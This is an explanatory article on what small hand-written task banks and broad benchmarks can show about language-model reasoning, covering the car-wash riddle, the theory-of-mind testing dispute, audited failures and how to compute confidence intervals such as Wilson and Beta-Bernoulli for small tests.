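# Small hand-written task banks and broad reasoning benchmarks: what each size of test can show

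## What are small task banks and broad benchmarks, and what is each for?

A large language model produces text in reply to text. Researchers mostly find out what a model can do by giving it questions with known answers and counting the correct replies. A stored set of such questions, with its answer key, is a task bank. Some banks hold only a dozen or a few dozen tasks, which one person or a small team wrote by hand to test one kind of reasoning. Others, called broad benchmarks, hold hundreds or thousands of questions on many subjects, and people usually compare models by one or a few overall scores. Both kinds of test produce percentages, but those percentages support quite different claims.

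### One task, taken apart

One example is a riddle in which somebody wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, use nearly the same riddle with a distance of 50 metres. The last row of the table is an illustration and comes from neither study.

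| | Prompt, paraphrased | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed task | My car needs a wash. The car wash is 100 metres from here. Do I walk or drive? | Drive |
| Variant, reworded | There is a car wash 50 metres from my house and my car is filthy. Should I go on foot or take the car? | Drive |
| Variant, altered | My car is at the car wash, clean and ready to collect. It is 100 metres from here. Do I walk or drive? | Walk |

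The seed task is the hand-written original. A variant is a reworded or altered version that also has a known correct answer, which may differ from the seed's. Any row of the table becomes an item once someone gives it to a model and scores the reply. A run is one sampled answer by one model to one prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can recommend driving in one run and walking in the next.

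A task family is a group of tasks meant to require the same kind of reasoning. The car wash task belongs to a family in which a vivid detail (the short distance) draws attention away from a precondition (the car must come along). Wu and colleagues wrote and generated many tasks of this kind, including one about carrying water in a slotted spoon and one about paying with a photograph of banknotes.

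Without these terms, it is easy to misread the size of a study. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question with six different sets of surrounding instructions, running each 20 times. The model scored 0% on the bare question, 85% when instructions made it spell out the situation and the task before answering, and 100% with all the additions together. The study had 120 runs but only six variants, one model and one seed task, so it provides a good deal of evidence about the car-wash question but very little about other riddles.

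### Three things called a seed

"Seed" is the word most likely to confuse a newcomer, because it has three meanings in this literature. The first is a hand-written task. Wu and colleagues start from "prototype seeds" that experts wrote and use a pipeline of language models to expand them into 1,145 items.

The other two meanings come from programming, where a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. A program given the same seed repeats the same "random" choices. "Five seeds" can mean five runs of the same prompt, where the seed controls how the model samples its answer, or five draws from a larger pool of prompts, where the seed controls which prompts are chosen.

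*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) uses "seed" both for a hand-written task and for a number that controls which prompts are drawn. Its task banks hold 12 and 18 "seed tasks", while most of its experiments use "three seeds", meaning three of those numbers. Each number starts five rounds of three prompts, which makes 45 prompts for each of the two drawing methods compared, and 90 answers in all. A reader could mistake "three seeds" to mean that the model answered every prompt three times. Using "seed task" for the hand-written task and "repeated runs" for fresh answers to the same prompt avoids this confusion.

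### Two traditions

Machine translation had hand-built test suites by 1990, the date of a paper on them that Isabelle, Cherry and Foster cite in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017). Their own set has 108 short English sentences, each with one feature that French handles differently. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", because the French verb swaps the roles. Three bilingual judges decided, yes or no, whether each translation got that one feature right, and ignored any other mistakes. All but one of the 26 subcategories had at least three sentences. The results show particular weaknesses, such as the "misses" type, where every system that the judges rated in full, including Google's, failed every sentence.

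Isabelle and colleagues also scored three of their four systems on a standard set of 3,003 sentences with BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely the words match a reference translation. The gaps between systems in BLEU did not match the gaps on the challenge set. One phrase-based system (the older technology) beat another by 2.3 BLEU points but by only one percentage point on the challenge set. A neural system beat the better of those two by only 0.4 BLEU points but by 21 percentage points on the challenge set. The researchers nonetheless saw a use for the large test, writing that random samples of real text remain necessary for predicting how a system will do on new text.

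Two papers from 2020 extended the approach to language processing generally. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that a single overall score hides where a model fails. They introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester fills in a grid with capabilities down the side (negation, names, order of events) and three types of test across the top. The first type checks simple cases with known answers. The second changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and checks that the output stays the same. The third makes a change that should push the output in a known direction. Commercial sentiment analysers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which are supposed to tell praise from complaint, failed on between 90% and 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

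A contrast set consists of existing test questions that experts have edited slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, a true caption about two dogs becomes false when "dogs" is changed to "cats". The altered row in the car-wash table is an edit of this kind. (Li's paper wrongly describes contrast sets as meaning-preserving edits.) Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, and found that models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. They acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot confirm an ability, since nobody can write out every similar question.

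Broad benchmarks instead collect many tasks into one test. The best-known example for reasoning is BIG-bench, which has more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how 23 of the harder tasks were selected to form BIG-Bench Hard. The selectors dropped, among others, tasks with fewer than 103 examples and tasks on which the best model already beat the average human rater. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) attribute the subset's popularity largely to the breadth of reasoning skills it covered, which led people to treat it as a stand-in for reasoning in general, and also to answers that simple rules could check. They wrote a replacement with 4,520 questions once the latest models were scoring above 90% and the old test could hardly tell them apart.

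Small task banks are mostly used to diagnose weaknesses, and broad benchmarks to cover many tasks and rank models. But a test's purpose depends on how its items were chosen, which the number of items doesn't show. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) has 102 or 105 tests (the paper gives both figures), about as many as Isabelle and colleagues had sentences. Yet it spreads them over 11 suites of everyday tasks, costs less than $50 for a full run, and is meant to compare models from seven companies every day. Wu and colleagues' set has 1,145 items but is diagnostic. Their pipeline kept questions that a strong model got wrong, and they say the set is meant to expose a weakness, not to estimate how often it appears in everyday use.

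### Two meanings of "accuracy"

A model's score of 80% on a test could describe how it does on those particular questions or on questions of that sort. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected score on exactly the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on all the potential items similar to them.

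To illustrate the difference between small task banks and broad benchmarks, suppose two models take a bank of 12 hand-written tasks, and each answers every task 100 times.

| Tasks | Model A, correct runs | Model B, correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tasks | 100 of 100 on each | 100 of 100 on each |
| 3 tasks | 90 of 100 on each | 10 of 100 on each |
| 2 tasks | 10 of 100 on each | 90 of 100 on each |
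| Score on the bank | 82.5% | 75.8% |

Model A leads by 6.7 percentage points. For these 12 tasks, the only uncertainty in that lead comes from the randomness of the answers, which is small with 100 runs per task. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 8 points. Model A would almost certainly lead again if the same tasks were run again.

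The 12 tasks can also be treated as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the standard error in this case: the standard deviation of the 12 task-by-task differences between the two models (0.53 here) is divided by the square root of 12. The standard error is now about 15 points, and the interval runs from about −24 to +37. A stricter calculation for so few tasks would make it even wider. On this reading, the data do not show which model is better.

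A leads because three of the tasks suit A and only two suit B. If the author had written one more task of the kind that suits B, the models would have tied at 76.9% each.

Miller's formula shows why more runs would not help. With n tasks and K runs of each,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

and the same form holds for the difference between two models. Raising K shrinks only the part that comes from the runs. In the example the spread between tasks already contributes some 380 times as much as the runs do, so a million runs per task would leave the wide interval where it is.

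Real tests can behave this way too. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, shows results for some of its 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also warns that the usual formula for error bars, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Evaluators therefore have to decide which accuracy they want to estimate before calculating anything, and many score reports leave this out.

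### Similar to what?

Generalized accuracy depends on what counts as a "similar" question. The calculation assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a larger population. Miller acknowledges this assumption and calls the population hypothetical, infinite and unseen. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the statistical conditions that researchers commonly recognise for a valid test: the items are independent draws from one distribution, or at least a representative sample of a population; the test set is independent of the test-takers; and the test set is large enough, which is the only condition about size.

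Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 43.3% included new items written by hand. Only 17.1% randomly sampled any of their tasks from a defined space, and 7.0% relied on random sampling entirely. Most of the benchmarks reviewed are not small hand-written banks, so large tests often lack random sampling too. One benchmark they discuss reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the score would not predict how a model does with large numbers.

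Adding more questions of the same kind to a benchmark does not establish which broader set of tasks they represent. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. A model that does well on them might be good at legal reasoning, or only good at answering legal questions when given the text. Both descriptions fit every scored item. They differ only when a request requires the model to find the current law itself, so another thousand questions with the text attached may never show which one is correct.

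Li's banks are somewhere in between. Every prompt comes from a fixed grammar with three options each for the answer format, the distracting material and the reading instruction. That makes 27 wordings of each task, or 324 possible prompts for the bank of 12. These prompts are a defined population, small enough to list in full, and a random sample of them can support an estimate of how often a model fails on those 324 prompts. But Li wrote the 12 underlying tasks, in three families, to bring out brittle behaviour, and did not sample them from a larger set of arithmetic or relation-tracking problems.

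## What can a dozen tasks establish?

A dozen tasks can be enough to prove that a model makes a certain kind of mistake. They are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't make that mistake, and poor evidence of how often the mistake occurs.

A single wrong answer refutes the claim that a model always solves riddles like the car-wash one, provided the riddle's answer key is sound. It doesn't matter that the author chose the riddle by hand, because "always" covers every riddle of that kind, including those a hostile examiner would pick. The refutation only has to show that the model fails at least one valid task of this kind, so it needs no minimum sample size.

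A rate claim, such as "this model fails 30% of these riddles", needs a representative sample of those riddles. One hand-picked failure shows only that the rate is above zero, and it doesn't reveal the cause. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may have failed to account for the need to bring the car, misread the question or learned a tendency to recommend exercise. The same model may be excellent at algebra, so the failure doesn't show that it reasons poorly in general.

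Passing is harder to interpret. A random guess at "walk or drive" is right half the time, and a model may have seen the riddle and its answer in training. Even without guessing or memorization, a model that fails one task in twenty will get all of 12 randomly chosen tasks right 54% of the time.

### From a wrong answer to an audited failure

An existence claim depends on a failure that is the model's fault, but an answer can be marked wrong for other reasons. The answer key may be wrong, the rewording may have changed the problem, or the scoring program may have parsed the reply incorrectly. Li's May 2026 study is mainly a procedure for ruling out these errors.

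The three task families are arithmetic problems with a tempting shortcut, problems about order or relations between objects, and short problems that require applying an abstract rule. Each prompt has three components. The answer format is a direct answer, a brief explanation or a check for tempting shortcuts. The distracting material is an irrelevant number, a sentence suggesting the shortcut, or nothing. The reading instruction is to take the problem in normal, reversed or interleaved order, although the sentences stay where they are. Li gave the prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-7B, three small open models from 2024 that are far weaker than today's best models.

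A scoring program then extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with the key. A mismatch does not yet count as an error. It sends the reply to a reviewer, who makes three decisions:

1. Does the prompt still pose the original problem, with the same facts, relations and correct answer?
2. Did the program extract the answer that the model actually settled on? A reply containing both "yes" and "no" can easily confuse it.
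3. Is that answer really wrong, and not the correct answer in other words?

A mismatch becomes an audited failure only if all three answers are yes. Disputed and unreviewed cases do not count. The table gives the results for the three audited slices of the study.

| Bank and models | Answers | Mismatches | Audited failures | Distinct prompts among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, all three models | 270 | 33 | 32 | 13 |
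| 18 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 18 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B, longer experiment | 192 | 26 | 24 | 12 |

The audit removed four of the 65 mismatches, all because of formatting or extraction problems. That hardly changes the totals, but it would matter a great deal to an argument that rested on a single wrong answer. Nobody reviewed the answers that the program marked correct, so a model that reached the right answer by bad reasoning still got credit, a limitation Li acknowledges.

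The last column is the best guide to the number of discoveries. In the longer experiment, 24 wrong answers came from only 12 prompts, because the same combination of task and wording came up more than once. A second wrong answer to the same prompt is evidence that the error recurs, but it doesn't reveal another weakness. In the first slice, the 32 failures came from 13 prompts, partly because different models failed the same ones. Even 13 may overstate the variety of weaknesses, since several prompts can be rewordings of one seed task.

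These failures refute the claim that any of the three models always solves the bank's problems however they are worded. Half of the data can also support a narrow claim about failure rates, because Li drew that half evenly from all the possible prompts. On the 12-task bank, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 4 of 45 such draws, Phi-3 Mini on 2 and Mistral-7B on 11. The margins of error are wide with so few draws, and Li reports no confidence intervals.

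Li cautions that the banks are not a broad reasoning benchmark, that the results don't cover reasoning in general, and that the failing prompts are not necessarily the hardest ones. The study is not meant for ranking models. Stronger claims would need larger frozen banks, repeated runs across models and seeds, and more manual review. The notes on each task record how its answer follows, but no independent party certified the bank.

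### Was the rewording to blame?

The study's stated motive is that presenting the same problem differently can change a model's behaviour. To attribute a particular failure to presentation, one has to know that the model solves the problem in its plain form.

Three of the grammar's 27 wordings of each task are close to a plain prompt, with no distractor and the normal reading order, so about five of every 45 evenly drawn prompts should be of this kind. But Li does not score them separately. If Qwen2.5-7B gets a ticket-counting problem wrong after reading a misleading sentence, the sentence may have misled it, or it may be unable to do the problem. Either way, the model failed a valid prompt, so the claim that such failures exist still holds. Showing that the wording caused the failure would require running each seed task in both plain and altered form, enough times to compare them.

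### Searching for failures

The other half of the prompts came from Li's Component-Adaptive Prompt Sampling (CAPS). Whenever a wording produces a mismatch, CAPS becomes more likely to choose that wording's components again. Over the three slices, CAPS produced 30 audited failures, and drawing evenly produced 31 with the same number of questions. Li concludes that the study gives no evidence of an advantage for CAPS.

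That conclusion is right, but the experiment was also a weak test of adaptive searching. In the longer experiment, CAPS started with equal chances for every option. One mismatch raised an option's chance in the next round only from 33% to about 35%, and each search ended after 24 prompts. The two methods' results also overlapped suspiciously, with 11 of the 12 failing prompts turning up under both. The 18-task bank allows 486 prompts, and each method drew 96 times. If they had chosen wordings independently, they would have shared about two of the 12. The most likely explanation is that both methods, which started from the same random-number seeds, drew mostly the same prompts, in which case the experiment came close to comparing a method with itself.

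### When a model passes: the theory-of-mind dispute

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one kind, called unexpected transfer, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and the child has to say where John will look. The right answer is the basket, because John doesn't know about the move. In the other kind, unexpected contents, somebody finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside.

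In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (February 2023), Kosinski gave a series of language models 40 new tasks, 20 of each of two kinds. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them before. Each task also had a reversed version, with the labels or locations swapped, and a model had to answer six questions correctly to solve it. GPT-3.5 solved 37 of the 40, about the level of nine-year-old children. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes the controversial conclusion that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself or the classic tests do not measure it.

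Ullman (2023) replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had handled correctly and altered each in four ways, so that a false belief was no longer the right answer. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when asked what the character believes or thinks.

| Story | Alteration | Probability of the wrong answer |
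|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam, who finds the bag, cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | 97% |
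| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Unlike Li's study, this one has the plain versions for comparison. GPT-3.5 had given the right answer to the same kind of question on the original stories with 98% or 99% probability, so the alterations did turn successes into failures. Each story also had a second, indirect prompt, for example about where John will look. Across both kinds of prompt, GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer on 15 of 16. An earlier version of the paper had reported all 16 as failures, but one of those came from an accidental double space in the prompt, which changed the model's preferred answer from popcorn to chocolate.

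Ullman argued that the eight failures should outweigh the average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the general method. Kosinski replied in his revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures neither prove that a model fails every task nor reveal the ratio of failures to passes.

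Both arguments are correct, but they address different claims. The alterations refute the claim that GPT-3.5 reliably applied a general rule about belief. They do not provide an estimate of how often it failed on false-belief stories, and Ullman did not offer one. It is harder to settle whether having an ability requires success every time. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used a set of false-belief questions on which adults score only 83%, and nobody concludes that adults lack theory of mind. A single error therefore shows that a model does not always succeed, without showing that it lacks the ability. But eight alterations that all lead the model confidently to the same wrong answer look more like evidence of a learned pattern than a series of slips.

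A failure on one of these tasks does not establish why the model failed. Kosinski points out that a model that fails with a transparent bag may not understand transparency. Similarly, Ullman notes that a model that fails when the cat is sitting on the basket might have trouble picturing the scene or telling "on" from "in".

### What the controls changed

The criticism improved the test. Kosinski revised the tasks in June and November 2023 and added three true-belief controls to each. These are nearly identical stories in which the character is not mistaken, for instance because she has looked inside the bag. A model that merely assumes the character is wrong will pass the false-belief story but fail the controls. Each story also had a reversed version, so each task now had eight scenarios and 16 prompts, for a total of 640 prompts across the 40 tasks. A model had to answer all 16 prompts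 correctly to solve a task.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when the items were revised, and to 20% when the controls were added. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, the version of the study published in *PNAS* in October 2024, reports the same final figures.

The test kept the same number of seed tasks, 40, throughout. GPT-3.5 went from solving nearly all of them to solving a fifth because the revised test ruled out easier ways to pass. Adding 40 more stories of the old type might never have done that. The comparison with children is loose because Kosinski scored the models more strictly than researchers usually score children. A model had to answer all 16 of a task's prompts correctly to solve it. If errors were independent across prompts, a model that answered 90% of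 single prompts correctly would solve only about 19% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve about 72%.

Controls rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. In a letter to the same journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that the controls were meant to exclude simple rules of thumb, but ask for tests of other explanations, such as associative learning. They recommend building a case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals and young children.

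*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a larger comparison from May 2024, shows why. It compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a battery of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs but did badly at recognising faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful without knowing it. LLaMA2 beat people only on faux pas. Follow-up questions changed the interpretation of both faux pas results. LLaMA2 seems to have been biased towards saying that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas test. GPT scored poorly because it avoided committing to a conclusion, not because it failed to make the inference.

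Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar bias in March 2026 using 12 scenarios. Each scenario has 16 versions, for a total of 192, half of them true-belief stories. Across 17 open models, larger ones did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so a test of false beliefs alone would have shown steady improvement with size. The word "thinks" partly explains the bias. People often say "Alex thinks X" when X is false, and a question containing the word pushed models towards the false-belief answer whether or not it was right. Ullman's figures fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 gave the wrong container a probability of 99% when asked what Mark thinks, but 54% when asked where he will look. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude only that a learned pattern can help or hinder whatever reasoning the models do, not that the models lack theory of mind.

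### What newer models do

Recent models pass the classic theory-of-mind tests almost perfectly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave these tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Grok made the only error, on a story about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers also wrote 14 new items on seven of Ullman's eight principles, in case the models had learned the published ones. The models solved most of the new items. Claude scored 10 out of 14 when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it did not.

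Nearly every model still failed the four items with transparent containers, or with an object on a container instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks on two of them, and every other score was zero. In one, a flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school, and Claude answered that he would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues count this as wrong because Adu would see the flower on entering, and they suspect the model needs to picture the room. Li's first and third audit questions are worth asking here. A reader could reasonably think that Adu goes to the chest first, out of habit, in which case the item is less clear than its answer key implies.

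Results on longer and harder tests differ from those on the classic ones. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test with 1,000 main questions about up to five layers of belief. When asked to answer directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92% right with one layer and 32.5% with four, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 69.5% and 16%. On the half of the questions that use narratives, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-6 Sol's four-layer score only to 42%. People got about 9% right at four and five layers combined, but this was a small pilot in which they could not reread the stories.

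You et al. also found that earlier tests were easier than they looked. For example, a question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, but if all four saw the cake's last move, and saw each other watching, a model only has to remember that move. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions required a separate event for each layer. For 85% of the 120, the answer was the same as for a question with fewer layers, or was the object's real location. The questions in a larger test can therefore share a shortcut just as easily as those in a test of a dozen.

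Failures on the longer tests are no easier to explain than those Ullman found. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a program to record where everything was and who had seen or heard what, then let the model answer from that record. On a benchmark of 600 questions about people's beliefs and goals, this raised GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 88.3%, above the human score of 82.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 69.4% to 90.9%. Most of the original errors therefore came from losing track of the story. But the researchers also read 40 of GPT-4o's remaining failures, on this benchmark and another, and judged that in 27 the record was correct and the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

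## How precise is a score from a few dozen tasks?

A model that can solve 70% of some kind of task will get at least 24 out of 30 right about one time in six. A score of 80% on a 30-task bank is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve more than 70% of such tasks.

The uncertainty in a score is easiest to calculate when the evaluator draws the tasks at random from the population that the claim is about, the tasks are unrelated to one another, and the model answers each task once. Rewordings of one seed task don't count as unrelated. Hand-written banks are rarely random samples, so error bars calculated this way are a best case for them.

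### The usual error bar

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Let p be the model's chance of getting a randomly drawn task right. The variance of a single score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring changes neither 1 nor 0, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the average score divides the variance by n², and the square root of the result is the standard error:

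standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The true value of p is unknown, so the usual method uses the observed score instead. A score of 24 out of 30 gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or 7.3 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 14.3 points, or about 66% to 94%.

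This calculation accounts for both the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs. That variation can be large. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives scores from 30% to 70% for the same model over 50 runs on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

### How it goes wrong

If the model gets all 30 tasks right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 30 tasks had proved that the model never fails. The same happens at 0%. Just short of a perfect score, the interval runs past the end of the scale. For 27 out of 30 it extends to 101%, and for 10 out of 12 to 104%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics test. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem.)

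Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove impossible values, but the interval would still miss the true rate too often. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 95% takes a 30-task test. It has a 21% chance of a perfect score, in which case the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true rate. Over repeated tests, the "95%" interval would contain the true rate only 78% of the time.

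Statisticians call this percentage the interval's coverage. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) used simulations to measure the coverage of several methods of calculating intervals for the performance of programs that sort text into categories. When there were fewer than 50 items and accuracy was high, the usual interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower.

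### Two better intervals

The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed score, which is unreliable when the sample is small. The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For a score of 24 out of 30, or 80%, the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. The standard error is 8.8 points at the lower end and 5.4 points at the upper end, so the observed score is 1.96 standard errors from each.

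Solving the equation gives a formula that is easy to use:

centre = (number correct + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(n × score × (1 − score) + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)

For a score of 24 out of 30, the centre is 76.6% and the half-width is 13.9 points, so the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The centre is lower than the observed 80%, as if the model had taken about four extra tasks and got half of them right. Anglin prefers a shortcut, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers before applying the usual formula. It gives 62% to 91%.

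The Beta-Bernoulli interval comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the rate after the test follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + number correct and 1 + number wrong. For 24 out of 30, this is Beta(25, 7). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 62.5% to 90.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

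The Beta-Bernoulli interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. The Wilson interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in roughly 95% of repeated tests. A third method, Clopper–Pearson, is guaranteed to capture it at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Here the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 61% to 92%.

Some recent studies of language models already report Wilson intervals. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) collected 30 responses per condition to a single scenario and gives an interval of 88.6% to 100% for behaviours that appeared in all 30. The paper warns that its intervals don't extend to other scenarios. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice that loses sight of the user's goal, reports a rate of 8 in 35 for DeepSeek-V3 on one family of items, with an interval of 12% to 39%.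 It sensibly advises readers to treat rates from so few items as a rough ordering. It also notes that this interval excludes zero, which adds no information because a Wilson interval excludes zero whenever there is at least one case.

Better formulas cannot make a small test precise. Anglin calculates that measuring an 80% rate to within 10 percentage points takes 61 items, to within 5 points takes 245, and to within 2.5 points takes 983. Halving the error takes about four times as many items.

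### When the model makes no mistakes

A clean record is common on small banks, and it is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With no failures in 18 tasks, the limit is 15%, so a model that fails more than one in seven such tasks on average could still pass all 18. With no failures, the limit is 22% for 12 tasks and 1% for 300. For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of tasks is a good approximation.

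These limits are one-sided because they only bound how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval allows for error in both directions, so its upper end is higher. For example, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports several results of 0 out of 18 with an interval of 0% to 18%, which matches the two-sided Wilson formula.

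An evaluator can also use the formula to plan a test. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 tasks in a row without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. If there is even one failure, the test needs to be longer.

### How many items are enough for the usual method?

Miller advises calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem, which he says applies to tests with "a large number of questions", but he doesn't say how large. Bowyer and colleagues tried to find where this advice fails.

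One simulation study drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, it simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 tests. It then counted how often the intervals from several methods contained the true accuracy. On the smallest tests, intervals from the usual method contained it much less often than they should have, and even at 100 items the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals contained it about as often as they should have at every size.

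The bootstrap, a popular alternative, did badly as well. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed answers, so after a perfect score every new sample is perfect and the estimated uncertainty is zero. Miller also advises against it in ordinary cases, but only because he considers it unnecessary.

At 100 items, the usual method's 95% intervals miss the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall "fairly catastrophic", which is too strong for this result. But the 7.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the usual method does worse near 0% and 100%. For a model whose true accuracy is 95%, the usual method's intervals at 100 items contain the true value about 88% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

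The simulation also favoured the Beta-Bernoulli method somewhat, because the accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the researchers drew accuracies from other distributions, the method's intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank as the tests grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so such a match does not explain its good results.

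The table compares the two formulas for a score of 80%.

| Items | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 59.8% to 100.2% | 54.8% to 93.0% |
| 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 300 | 75.5% to 84.5% | 75.1% to 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

At 1,000 items the choice of formula makes no practical difference, and Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the usual method works for tests with thousands of items. They disagree about tests with fewer than a few hundred items, such as HumanEval, the 164-question coding test in one of Miller's examples. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact cut-off because it would depend on the case. Evaluators don't need one, because the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and does no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to use anything else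 for a single score.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 24 of 30 tasks right and model B gets 18, a lead of 20 percentage points. If the two models had taken different sets of 30 tasks, the variances of their scores would add. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.16 ÷ 30 + 0.24 ÷ 30), or 11.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −3 to +43 points.

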